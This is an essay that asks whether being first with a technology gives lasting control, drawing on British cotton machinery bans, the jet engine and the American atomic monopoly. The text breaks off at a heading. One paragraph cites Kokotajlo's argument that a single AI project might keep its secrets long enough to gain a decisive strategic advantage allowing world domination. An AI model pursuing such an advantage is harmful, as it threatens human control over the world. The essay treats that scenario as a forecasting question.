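# Does controlling the first instance of a technology give lasting control over it?

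## What being first and having control mean

The first developer of a technology is the state, firm or laboratory that first makes it work. A follower is anyone who makes the same technology work later, by any route. Until a follower appears, the first developer has exclusive control, meaning that it alone can make or use the technology or decide who else may. Governments and firms have defended exclusive control for centuries with secrecy, patents and export bans, and many people now expect the first developer of highly capable AI to gain a great deal from it. Whether they are right depends on how long exclusive control lasts and how much influence over the technology the first developer keeps afterward.

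Parliament tried hard to keep Britain's cotton machinery from leaving the country. In July 1769 Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a water-powered spinning machine that drew out cotton between rollers. In 1771 he started a mill at Cromford in Derbyshire that became the model for factories in Britain and abroad.

### Britain's bans on artisans and machines

From 1719, British law restricted the emigration of skilled workers. Anyone who enticed a metalworker or clockmaker abroad risked a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison, as the government reminded its subjects in The Gazette, its official newspaper, in December 1814. An artisan who worked abroad and ignored a warning to come home within six months forfeited his lands and goods, could no longer inherit, and became an alien. An Act of 1749 raised the penalty for enticement to £500 a worker and a year in prison, and barred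 the export of tools for making wool and silk. Parliament extended the export ban to cotton machinery from 1774, and to iron and steel machinery over the next dozen years. The bans also covered machine parts, models and plans, according to another notice in The Gazette.

Samuel Slater left for America anyway in 1789, drawn by American bounties for textile technology. He had trained under Jedediah Strutt, Arkwright's partner, and had risen to overseer. According to the US National Park Service's *Lowell, Story of an Industrial City*, he passed as a farmer and carried the details of the water frame in his memory, where customs officers could not find them. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island mill owner, already had a 32-spindle frame of Arkwright's pattern but nobody who could make it run. Slater wrote to him that December offering his services. The mill they set up at Pawtucket began work on 20 December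 1790, according to the Library of Congress' *First American Cotton Mill*.

Europe relied more on industrial piracy. Johann Gottfried Brügelmann, the German pioneer, got Arkwright's methods through a go-between who persuaded workers from Cromford and Nottingham to move to Ratingen. In 1788 there were five Arkwright-type mills in Germany and four in France, compared with 208 in Great Britain, according to *History & Development*, Derwent Valley Mills' history of Arkwright's mills and their neighbours.

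Parliament repealed the ban on artisans emigrating in 1824 and the ban on exporting machines in 1843. The first repeal followed a select committee report, whose resolutions are printed in Hansard, the official record of debates. The committee found that many able artisans had left despite the laws, and that stopping a determined one was extremely difficult, if not impossible. By 1843 the ban on machines had become rather absurd, because artisans could leave freely and steam engines and machine tools could be exported. A foreigner could legally buy the equipment for making the machines he could not legally buy. The Board of Trade, which issued export licences, allowed heavy machinery out but held back light and ingenious machinery. In the Commons debate of February 1841, recorded in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, the Manchester member Mark Philips described a man who shipped 500 spiral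 cutters, used for finishing woollen cloth, by declaring them as chaff cutters, and boasted about it.

Philips also read out the smugglers' rates, which were a premium of 40 to 50 per cent for bulky machinery, 10 to 25 per cent for small machinery, and about 25 per cent for the whole equipment of a cotton mill. If those rates are right, the prohibition worked like an export tax of about a quarter on anyone willing to break the law. The figures came from machine-makers who wanted the trade legalised, so they had a reason to make the ban look futile. But the government also concluded that the ban could not work. Lord Dalhousie told the Lords in 1843 that it was "absolutely impossible to prohibit" the export, since machines left the country in detached pieces and a customs officer could not call any single piece a prohibited article (Hansard). The historian David Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the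 Flood*, worked through the Board of Trade's own papers and found that the policy grew more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite much ingenuity from the officials who ran it.

Lord Stanhope dissented. He thought Parliament could still stop the smuggling by requiring machine-makers to report their customers to the authorities, and that Britain was giving away an advantage it could have kept. Nobody tried his scheme, so the failure of this ban doesn't show that every ban would have failed.

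### How the milestone changes the lag

The lag is the time between the first developer's working demonstration of a technology and a follower's. The deployment lag is the time between the first developer's use of it in useful numbers and a follower's. The two can differ by decades, and each depends on which event one picks as the milestone.

| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Cromford mill, 1771 | First American cotton mill, at Beverly, Massachusetts, 1787 | 16 |
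| Cromford mill, 1771 | Slater's mill at Pawtucket, 1790 | 19 |
| Arkwright's patent, 1769 | Slater's mill at Pawtucket, 1790 | 21 |
| Britain has 60 mills, by 1788 at the latest | United States has about 60 mills, around 1810 | 22 or more |
| Cartwright's power loom patent, 1785 | First American power loom, 1813 | 28 |

These figures are all correct, but they support different conclusions. The Beverly mill, which suggests a short lead, opened in 1787 but struggled with its machines, and the National Park Service calls Slater's the first permanent American cotton spinning mill. The power loom suggests a long lead, but that figure probably overstates Britain's lead the most, because it counts from a patent rather than a working demonstration. Saylor Academy's *Technological Developments in Textiles* dates Edmund Cartwright's patent to 1785. If a loom fit for daily work in a mill came later,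 counting from that loom would shorten the lag.

The deployment figure also depends on how many mills count as useful numbers. A threshold of 60 is convenient only because the United States had 61 mills, with some 31,000 spindles, about 1810. If the threshold is five mills, Germany reached it by 1788, no more than 17 years after Cromford.

It also matters who counts as the first developer. Britain had exclusive control until the first continental mills of the 1780s, but Arkwright faced rivals within Britain. Cotton spinning was so profitable that some of them built mills in defiance of his patents, and the rest quickly followed when the patents fell in 1785. A firm can lose its lead to rivals at home while its country keeps one over the rest of the world, and the reverse can happen too.

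### Four things a first developer may control

Talk of controlling a technology runs together several powers that need not go together.

The most obvious kind of control is over possession, meaning who has the technology at all. Britain's laws aimed almost entirely at this. The end of this control is also the easiest to date, since it comes when a second country has a working mill.

Norms are shared expectations, written or unwritten, about how a technology may be used. The early mills set a norm of employing children, almost by accident. Arkwright chose Cromford partly because the lead-mining district around it offered plenty of child labour, and he built his machines at a scale that children could tend. Slater's first workforce at Pawtucket was nine children between the ages of seven and twelve. No British authority could have imposed this practice on Rhode Island, and none tried. Slater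 brought with him the way of running a mill that he knew. The early British mills thus influenced American practice without controlling it, and that influence reached the United States because the ban on artisans emigrating had failed.

Safety practice means the tests, safeguards and procedures that developers follow to prevent accidents and misuse. It spreads less reliably than norms do. A follower who copies a machine from a smuggled specimen gets the mechanism but learns nothing about how its makers kept it from hurting people, unless drawings or a hired worker provide that information. Whether the first developer's precautions spread with a technology therefore depends partly on how the technology spreads.

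The last kind of control is over deployment, meaning when, where and on what scale people use the technology. Until 1785 Arkwright could control this by granting or refusing licences, except when people ignored the law. Britain as a whole had narrower control. It could set the pace of its own mills and, through the Board of Trade, delay the export of some machines.

A first developer can lose one of these and keep another. By 1841 Britain had lost sole possession of its spinning machines. Emerson Tennent, the member for Belfast, told the Commons that he had seen rooms in Berlin holding models or originals of every complex spinning machine in use in England, and that his hosts assured him they got the newest improvements as soon as they appeared. Yet Britain still led in use. By Tennent's figures, a linen mill at Ghent had cost about £8 a spindle, while Belfast could put up better machinery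 for £4 10s. to £5, and continental buyers would pay 50 to 75 per cent over the English price for English machines.

### How followers catch up, and what slows them

Followers in the cotton industry used many routes to get the technology. Some hired people, as Brown hired Slater and Brügelmann's agent hired Arkwright's workers. Tennent visited a machine works in Hamburg that had an English director, English workmen, English tools and English coal. Governments also paid for espionage. John Holker, a Jacobite born near Manchester, spent decades working for the French state, investigating English industrial methods, collecting samples and tools, and luring experienced workmen across the Channel, according to the European Route of Industrial Heritage's *On Early Technology Transfer*.

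Foreigners also bought British technology, both legally and illegally. The official value of licensed and unrestricted exports of British machinery rose from about £60,000 in 1831 to £387,000 in 1840. Because of the export ban, a British inventor could patent a machine on the Continent but could not legally ship it there, so he sold the patent to a foreigner along with drawings and usually a smuggled model.

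A follower needs only a specimen and a good workshop to copy the product. Manchester's manufacturers remembered that Scotland had bought all its first spinning machinery from Lancashire and had soon learned to build its own, and they expected the Continent to do the same. Independent invention, in which a follower develops the technology without the first developer's help, is the hardest route to find in this history. The closest example came after followers knew the basic machines, when Americans devised some of the most important later improvements in cotton spinning and patented them in England, so knowledge was by then flowing back.

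In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that innovations get out in three ways: leaks, spies, and selling or using them in ways that make them easy to copy. He cites Britain's failure to keep its textile machinery secret but doubts that it is much evidence about AI, because a whole economy leaks far more than a single project does. An AI project might therefore keep its secrets long enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Kokotajlo has a point that a single project has fewer ways to leak, but even one leak can matter. Samuel Slater, an overseer who had memorized the British designs, did a great deal for the American textile industry, and mechanics who trained under him did most of the rest.

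Followers were held back by expensive materials and a shortage of factories, and seldom by ignorance of the design. Coal on the Continent cost twice as much as in Britain, and iron was more expensive and of lower quality. The scarcest factories were the workshops that could cut metal accurately enough to build the machines, which is why Tennent thought the free export of machine tools was such a blunder. Money mattered too, as the bill for the Ghent mill suggests.

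Tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and can't get from blueprints or papers, was probably the tightest limit on the technology's spread in the early years. Brown's frame, for example, sat complete but useless in Rhode Island until someone arrived who had run such a machine. According to the Derwent Valley Mills account, the scarcest skill was coordinating a whole sequence of processes, and the shortage of people who had it did as much as anything to determine how fast the system spread.

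A follower may also stay behind because it does not want the technology yet. In *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (2007), the economic historian Robert Allen calculated that the spinning jenny, a multi-spindle machine of the 1760s, was profitable in Britain, where wages were high compared with the price of equipment, but not in France or India. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese put more weight on demand: a machine had to sell enough extra output to repay its cost, and for some time only England's market was large enough. Under either explanation, France's long lag does not show that Britain guarded the jenny well.

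It is hard to isolate how much the bans contributed to the American lag of some twenty years. In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy studies the Philadelphia region and attributes the timing to a combination of market forces, technical limits and deliberate efforts for and against the transfer. The bans may have delayed the transfer by a few years. Tennent and Dalhousie both argued that the bans did harm in the long run because they drove foreigners to build their own machine works. That is plausible, but neither man could say how fast those works would have grown if English machines had been on open sale.

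### First, or merely strongest?

William Huskisson, then the minister in charge of trade, told the Commons in 1825 that he hoped an inquiry would show how much of Britain's superiority in manufactures came from machinery and how much from "other causes". The same question applies whenever a first developer goes on to dominate. Britain had the water frame first, but it also had cheap coal, good iron, plenty of mechanics and a large market. Allen argues that high wages made spinning machines worth inventing in Britain. Those wages also made the machines worth installing there in large numbers, so it is even harder to tell how much being first mattered. A country with those conditions might have led the cotton trade even if a Frenchman had built the first frame.

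By 1841, Britain's rivals had its machines, its tools and many of its workmen but still could not match its prices, so exclusive possession of these cannot have kept Britain ahead. Dalhousie credited coal and iron for its lead. But British mills had also been running for seventy years, and their early start had given them time to build up skill.

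## Jet engines since 1930

A turbojet pushes an aircraft forward by throwing hot gas out of its back. A spinning compressor at the front squeezes incoming air, which then burns with fuel in a combustion chamber. The hot gas expands toward the nozzle through the turbine, a wheel ringed with blades that takes just enough energy from the gas to turn the compressor. The turbine is the hard part to build. Hotter gas gives more thrust for the same engine weight, but the blades sit in that gas while spinning thousands of times a minute, and metal under that heat and load slowly stretches, a process called creep. A prototype that the German engineer Hans von Ohain had his mechanic build in 1934 soon burned out because its metals could not stand the temperature.

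### Two countries, each first at something

Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet in 1930. The British government showed no interest for five years, according to GE Aerospace, the American engine maker. Then a London investment house funded a company, Power Jets, and the RAF let Whittle work for it part-time. His engine first ran in April 1937. In Germany, Hans von Ohain, working for the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel, ran his own engine that September, on hydrogen. Heinkel's He 178 made the world's first turbojet flight on 27 August 1939, and Britain's Gloster E.28/39 flew in May 1941.

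Whittle and von Ohain invented the engine independently, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, a government body that marked a century of powered flight. That is mostly true, though von Ohain had read and criticised Whittle's patent before filing his own in 1935. He could learn little from the patent beyond the idea, and still had to find out for himself how to make an engine run.

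| Milestone | Germany | Britain | Who led, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine runs on a test stand | September 1937 | April 1937 | Britain, 5 months |
| First jet aircraft flies | August 1939 | May 1941 | Germany, almost 21 months |
| First wartime jet fighter flies on jet power | July 1942 (Messerschmitt Me 262) | March 1943 (Gloster Meteor) | Germany, over 7 months |
| That fighter first sees action | July 1944 | July 1944 | Germany, a few days |

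Britain was the first to run a jet engine on a test stand and Germany was the first to fly a jet, but neither lead gave much advantage by 1944. Heinkel had built the He 178 as a private venture and kept it fairly secret, without backing from the German air force, so its 1939 flight did not put Germany's whole aircraft industry to work on jets. The Me 262 used engines from another firm, Junkers. Their design was advanced, but they wore out quickly because wartime Germany lacked the rare metals needed for heat-resistant parts. The fighter also burned so much fuel that it spent most of its time on the ground, where Allied aircraft could attack it. Britain's Meteor was slower and at first stayed at home to defend the country. Germany had flown a jet nearly two years before Britain, but took longer than that to turn the technology into a weapon.

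### A gift, some captured engines and a sale

The United States caught up with Britain's help. In April 1941 General Henry "Hap" Arnold, the US Army's deputy chief of staff for air, saw the British jet programme and came home determined to have one. The Secretary of State and the British ambassador negotiated how to share the secrets. That September the Army chose General Electric (GE) to build 15 engines to Whittle's design, for three aircraft that Bell would make. GE had long experience with turbosuperchargers, which use a piston engine's exhaust to force more air into it. According to GE Aerospace's *Testing... Testing... 1, 2, 3*, the Army passed over the established engine companies because they might oppose "such an unorthodox form of propulsion".

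GE's engineers had an engine running by 18 April 1942, about seven months after the Army chose the firm. Bell's XP-59A flew on 1 October 1942, some 17 months after the E.28/39 and just over three years after the He 178. In its own history, GE calls Whittle's assistance a critical turning point and essential to the American effort to regain a leading role in aircraft engines. GE has little reason to exaggerate how much a foreigner helped it, so this account is probably fair. Lockheed then put a British engine in the first version of the P-80, America's first operational jet fighter.

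Straight after the war, Soviet factories copied the Junkers and BMW jet engines that Germany had developed, and the copies had the same short service lives as the originals. In 1946 the British government under Clement Attlee, hoping for better relations with Moscow, let Rolls-Royce sell the Soviets two of its newest engines, the Nene and the Derwent V. The Nene had first run in October 1944 and was then the most powerful jet engine in the world, though British aircraft makers used it little.

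The Soviet copying of the Derwent illustrates which parts of an engine are easy to imitate. Vladimir Klimov's design bureau analysed the materials and produced metric drawings fairly quickly, but the turbine alloy, Nimonic 80, took much longer to replace. Soviet metallurgists found a nickel alloy that matched it at high temperature but did not resist creep. When the copy went on test on 31 December 1947, uneven combustion cracked its combustion chambers. The factories still built about 859 copies.

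The British Nene engine mattered more, although Britain itself barely used it. Klimov developed it into the VK-1, which first ran in 1947, about three years after the Nene. The Nene and its Soviet descendants powered the MiG-15, a swept-wing fighter that first flew in December 1947 and entered service in 1949. Soviet factories built more than 13,000 MiG-15s. In the Korean War the MiG-15 outclassed the straight-winged jets it met, including the US Navy's Grumman Panther, which also had a Nene engine, built in America under licence by Pratt & Whitney.

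British textile machinery had spread abroad in spite of the law, but the British government let the jet engine leave the country, once to an ally and once to a country that became an adversary within a few years. A first developer's exclusive control therefore depends partly on whether it still wants that control. In 1941 Britain was at war, and an American jet industry was more useful to it than a monopoly.

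### The Comet

Britain also had the first jet airliner, and this time its lead in use was long. De Havilland began designing the Comet in September 1946. The state airline, BOAC, and the Ministry of Supply agreed to buy it in January 1947, two and a half years before the prototype flew, so the factory could prepare for production early. The Comet began carrying passengers on 2 May 1952, and the next jet airliner to do so was the Soviet Tupolev Tu-104 in 1956.

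To be profitable, the Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the day. Its cabin therefore had to withstand a pressure difference between inside and outside about 50 per cent greater than usual. British and international rules required a cabin to show no permanent deformation at one and a third times its working pressure. De Havilland knew it was going beyond anyone's experience, so it tested to twice the working pressure. The firm and Britain's Air Registration Board believed that a cabin that survived this would never fail from fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads.

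In June 1953, with Comets already in service, the Board proposed that makers test pressurised cabins for fatigue directly. De Havilland repeatedly pressurised a section of cabin from its earlier trials. It cracked at the corner of a window after 16,000 cycles. The company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights, so the result looked reassuring.

A de Havilland Comet broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta on 2 May 1953, and the Indian inquiry blamed the storm. A second broke up near Elba on 10 January 1954, killing all 35 people aboard. BOAC stopped flying its Comets while de Havilland modified every part it thought might have caused the disaster, but the company did not consider fuselage fatigue a possible cause. Flights resumed on 23 March, and sixteen days later a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. The authorities withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness,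 and the Comet did not carry airline passengers again for four years.

Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's research centre at Farnborough, put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of flight. Because water hardly compresses, a rupture would tear the cabin open without blowing it apart, so they could study the damage. The aircraft had made 1,230 real flights, and its cabin split at the corner of an escape hatch after about 1,830 more simulated in the tank. The Elba aircraft had failed after 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft after 900.

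De Havilland's test section lasted 16,000 cycles, compared with some 3,000 in the tank, because the engineers had first loaded it to twice the working pressure. This permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, which lowered the stress there every time they applied normal pressure afterwards. The section was therefore much more durable than any Comet carrying passengers. The company had also greatly underestimated the stress at the corners. It had calculated an average of about 28,000 pounds per square inch for the area around a corner, but the experts advising the public inquiry estimated that the stress at the edge itself was probably over 40,000. The metal broke at about 65,000.

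The inquiry's report, the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), found no negligence. De Havilland had followed what engineers then regarded as good practice, and nobody knew enough to do much better. The report advised that makers would probably need to test two complete cabins, one under steady loads and the other under repeated ones. In July 1956 Britain changed its rules to require a repeated-loading test on a complete cabin that had not already been through strength tests, which removed the flaw in testing that had misled de Havilland.

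De Havilland published what it had learned from the Comet in its own magazine and discussed it with organisations abroad, according to *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance. In *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls the Comet the aircraft from which the whole industry learned how pressurised fuselages fatigue. Slides by the FAA (2011) on the history of American fatigue rules put the Comet first in a series of accidents that shaped them. As the first developer, De Havilland influenced safety practice internationally, but it did so by freely sharing the results of an investigation that its own disasters had forced.

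How much Boeing's designers learned from the Comet is less certain. Boeing used a "fail-safe" approach, which gives a structure spare load paths and features that stop a crack from spreading, whereas de Havilland had assigned each critical part a safe working life. But the prototype of the Boeing 707 flew on 15 July 1954, three weeks after the crack appeared in the tank test at Farnborough, so Boeing cannot have taken its basic design from the British findings, although it had several years to apply them before the 707 carried passengers.

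A redesigned Comet opened the first transatlantic jet service on 4 October 1958, and the Boeing 707 began its own on 26 October. A British lead of more than six years over Boeing had shrunk to 22 days on the most important route, and the 707 was larger. Douglas followed with the DC-8 in 1959. De Havilland built 114 Comets, including prototypes, while Boeing and Douglas each sold several hundred of their first jets.

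The crashes cost de Havilland four years of sales, but they don't explain all of this. Boeing started its prototype in 1952, when the Comet's record was still clean, and spent $16 million on it with no committed customers. Even without the crashes, the Comet would have faced a bigger rival at the end of the decade. It would have had a larger fleet in service and a better reputation by then, but there is no way to tell how much that would have helped de Havilland.

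### Why a few early followers still lead

GE, Pratt & Whitney, Rolls-Royce and France's Safran now make the engines of nearly every large Western airliner. Airlines can choose between a GE-Safran joint venture and Pratt & Whitney for the Airbus A320neo, and between GE and Rolls-Royce for the Boeing 787. None of the four was the first to run or fly a jet engine. GE started from Whittle's design and Pratt & Whitney from a licensed Nene. Rolls-Royce took over development of Whittle's engine for the Meteor in 1943, and Safran's predecessor Snecma built its first successful jet, the Atar, with a team of engineers from BMW.

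Both pioneers stopped building jet engines. The British government nationalised Power Jets in 1944 and soon took it out of engine building, and Germany's defeat ended Heinkel's engine work. The firms that lasted all entered in the 1940s, when a newcomer could still learn the whole technology from one imported engine, and then had governments that bought their products for decades. American military spending was by far the largest source of these orders.

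Later entrants have to build a more difficult turbine than the early manufacturers did. In a modern engine, the gas reaching the first row of blades is hotter than the melting point of the blades' metal. Manufacturers cast each blade as a single crystal of nickel alloy, because creep does much of its damage along the boundaries between crystals. They also run cooler air through fine channels inside the blade and coat the outside with ceramic. A competitor can cut open a blade to learn its shape and composition, but not how quickly the foundry drew the mould out of the furnace or what its staff learned from thousands of discarded castings. Moses Brown's spinning frame in Rhode Island sat idle for lack of similar tacit knowledge, which Samuel Slater was able to supply, but no one person could bring everything needed to make these blades. The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli make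 a similar argument about modern weapons in general.

Certification adds more years, because regulators want evidence of how an airliner engine performs at high altitude, in ice, when it takes in water and when a bird hits it. Airlines also want to know how often the engine will need repair, which only years of flying can show. A newcomer therefore has to persuade a cautious buyer to go first, while established firms can point to millions of hours in service.

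### China's long pursuit

China shows how long catching up can take, even for a large state that spends heavily. It began building jet engines in the 1950s with the WP-5, its version of the Soviet VK-1, which was itself derived from the Nene. Designing its own proved much harder. In 1986 the government cancelled the WS-6, a turbofan (a jet engine whose large front fan also pushes air around the hot core), without having produced a workable engine. The WS-10, which drew on the WS-6 work and on the design of the CFM56, a Franco-American airliner engine, first ran in the 1990s. Chinese media reported that factories made 266 of them between 2010 and 2012 for one fighter programme.

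China's J-20 stealth fighter first flew with Russian engines derived from the AL-31, a 1980s design. A version with Chinese engines appeared in public at the Zhuhai airshow in 2021 (Li, 2026, *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A*). China is now also replacing the Russian engines in its J-15T carrier fighter, according to a Russian news report of 3 December 2026 (Lenta.ru, *Стремление Китая отказаться от российских АЛ-31Ф оценили*).

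The designers of the next engine, the WS-15, reportedly aim for 40,000 pounds of thrust, compared with 32,000 to 35,000 for the best versions of the WS-10. They also want the J-20 to fly supersonic for long periods without afterburner, which gives extra thrust but burns a lot of fuel, and which fighters normally need to fly that fast. The American F-22 has done this in service since 2005. The WS-15 first ran in 2006, and a J-20 prototype reportedly flew with two of them in 2023. But the upgraded J-20As that rehearsed at Zhuhai on 4 December 2026 still had WS-10 engines, as Newdick (2026), in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, noted from the shape of their nozzles. He thinks that the newer engine may still have problems, or that the air force may find the WS-10 good enough. Two aircraft at an airshow are not enough to tell which, and it remains unclear how many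 WS-15s are in service. Still, China no longer needs Russia to power its best fighters.

China's position in airliner engines is weaker. Its C919, a single-aisle jet that entered service in May 2023, flies on the LEAP-1C from the GE and Safran joint venture. The Chinese replacement, the CJ-1000A, was in the final stages of certification by November 2023 (Yicai, *Chinese, US, Russian Firms Showcase Latest Jet Engines at Shanghai Airshow*). Three years later it has passed most of its tests, and people in the industry expect a certificate in 2027 or 2028 (于, 2026, *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步*, Guancha). The C919 will then need new approval with that engine, since changing an airliner's engines alters the loads on its structure and the airflow over its wings. Analysts expect mass production around 2030 (Kok, 2026, *Why China is racing to develop its own commercial jet engine*). China's aviation regulator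 can certify the engine for use at home, but that will not be enough for every foreign customer. An executive of Malaysia Airlines' parent company said that approval by Western regulators would improve the C919's chances (Chen, 2026, *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred*). European test pilots were finishing their flights in the aircraft that same month, though nobody could say when a certificate would follow (Chen, 2026, *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet*).

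This dependence gives the leading engine makers' governments power over deployment. During the trade dispute of 2025, the Trump administration suspended exports of aircraft engines, including the LEAP-1C, to China, and later restored the licences. The United States could do this because American firms were still ahead, not because of who built the first jet engine. The suspension also gave China more reason to finish its own engine, much as Lord Dalhousie had said of the ban on exporting British machinery. Wang Jian, a former chief engineer at China Southern Airlines' base in Zhuhai, said that the CJ-1000A was not meant to replace every imported engine, but that China needed it for reasons that went far beyond its commercial use.

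## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949, and the tests that followed

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that can split others, and in enough of the right material this chain reaction grows into an explosion. Bomb-makers in the 1940s could use two such fissile materials, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and separating it takes enormous effort. Plutonium forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor. The United States tested the first atomic bomb, which used plutonium, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first four years and six weeks later, on 29 August 1949. Unlike Britain with the jet engine, the American government had meant to keep the bomb to itself.

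### Germany was barely in the race

The American project began out of fear of a German bomb. The German chemist Otto Hahn had discovered fission in December 1938, and by the following April the German war office had a secret nuclear project. It never grew into a serious attempt at a weapon. The philosopher Toby Ord describes what went wrong in *Lessons from the development of the atomic bomb* (2022). German physicists mismeasured the quality of graphite and gave up on it as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. That left them dependent on scarce heavy water. They mostly arranged their uranium in layers, and tried the much better lattice arrangement only in February 1945, weeks before Allied troops arrived. They never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), by the CIA's Donald Steury, says the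 physicist Werner Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him, but that cannot be right, because his team had no working reactor and no supply of uranium-235.

The Allies repeatedly sabotaged the heavy water plant in Norway, yet did surprisingly little spying on the German project itself until after D-Day. By then the American Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people and cost about 0.4 per cent of the country's annual output. Without the supposed race with Germany, Congress and the president would probably not have spent so much on an untried weapon, and the bomb would have come later. After overestimating the German project during the war, American officials underestimated the Soviet one.

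### What set the pace

Physicists in several countries had the main ideas early. The Americans worked out in May 1940 that a reactor should make material for a bomb, the Germans in July 1940 and the British in early 1941. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to producing material for the bombs. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, most of which separated uranium-235, took 60 per cent, and the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, took another 20 per cent. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took 4 per cent.

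The United States and Britain therefore tried to keep other countries from getting uranium. By the end of the war they controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore, and they later restricted exports of equipment for processing it. American plants had ore that was more than half uranium, while Soviet plants often had to use ore with only 1 or 2 per cent. But low-grade ore is common, and a government willing to pay for it can use it. The Red Army also seized uranium in Germany. According to Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, this brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year.

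Soviet spies saved more time, and Ord gives the usual estimate of one to two years. Soviet physicists had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, so they thought a reactor needed uranium enriched in uranium-235. In 1943 they learned from spies that the Americans and British were building reactors for natural uranium, and almost immediately found the lattice arrangement for themselves. Spies also told them about plutonium that year. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had gone to Los Alamos with the British team, gave them a very detailed account of the implosion bomb, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. The first Soviet bomb was of this type, and the Lyncean Group, which publishes notes on nuclear history, thinks it may have been very similar to the one dropped on Nagasaki.

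Adding the time saved by the German uranium to the time saved by espionage suggests that the Soviet test might otherwise have come in 1951 or 1952. That estimate is probably too late. The savings overlap, because the programme could make little use of a finished design while it was still waiting for plutonium.

The United States gave some of the information away. On 12 August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Manhattan Project had worked. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted the report to make clear what his scientists could and could not discuss. The Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in Russian. The first edition mentioned reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and suppress the chain reaction. Groves had that sentence removed from the second edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two editions realized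 that it must be important.

After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible. Until then, a state had to risk a vast sum on something that might never work. Stalin launched a crash programme that same month. One historian estimates that it cost more than the Manhattan Project, even with the help of espionage.

In August 1946 Congress cut off the remaining official help by passing the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act after Senator Brien McMahon, its principal author according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). The Act put nuclear weapons under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and barred the sharing of atomic secrets with any foreign country, including Britain. British scientists had started the first concerted bomb programme and had explained to the Americans why a uranium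 bomb needs fast neutrons, which the American programme had missed for two years. Britain had then merged its programme into the Manhattan Project, and in 1944 Roosevelt had promised Churchill that the collaboration would continue after the war.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 came too late to keep the bomb's design from Moscow, because Klaus Fuchs had already handed it over. The Act mainly hurt Britain, an ally, which decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union's first test. It is hard to tell how much the Act slowed Britain, since the country was also short of money and had to build its own reactors. Congress let the two countries share weapon designs again in 1958, the year after Britain showed that it could make a hydrogen bomb alone.

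### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

Groves told Congress that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build an atomic bomb. President Truman thought it would never match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks, a defence website. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Many scientists later guessed 1952, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected the mid to late 1950s, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010).

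These people disagreed mainly about whether building the bomb depended on secret knowledge or industrial capacity. Much of the public believed in a single "atomic secret", though scientists kept explaining that the basic physics was already in print. Groves knew this, but he did not believe that Soviet industry could build a bomb. In 1948 he compared the Soviet Union to an oxcart and the United States to an automobile. He also thought that the Soviet Union had too little good uranium and could not use its poor ore without a revolution in extraction methods.

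The CIA had physicists and engineers working on when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, but its forecasts became less accurate. In October 1946 it expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. It repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. Its analysts were still giving mid-1953 three days before Truman announced the explosion that September, as Burr notes in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*.

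Analysts underestimated the Soviet uranium supply because they relied on pre-war geological surveys and trusted export controls to hold. In 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. American output was 3 to 5 tons a year, and calcium that pure had no use except in making uranium metal. At that rate, Soviet plants could have been producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Analysts dismissed this as impossible because the geological figures showed too little ore.

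The American project was a fairly good guide to how long the Soviet one would take, though Steury also blames the analysts for using it that way. The Manhattan Project took about 31 months to get from its first reactor, in December 1942, to its first bomb. In June 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had at best a small pilot reactor, added the same interval, and got January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. The first Soviet reactor had started in December 1946, and counting from there gives August 1949, the month of the test. The exact match is partly luck, but the January 1950 date, which the CIA set aside as a worst case, was much closer than its preferred forecast. The policy of denying uranium to the Soviet Union may have misled the Americans as much as it delayed Kurchatov.

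### What the monopoly achieved

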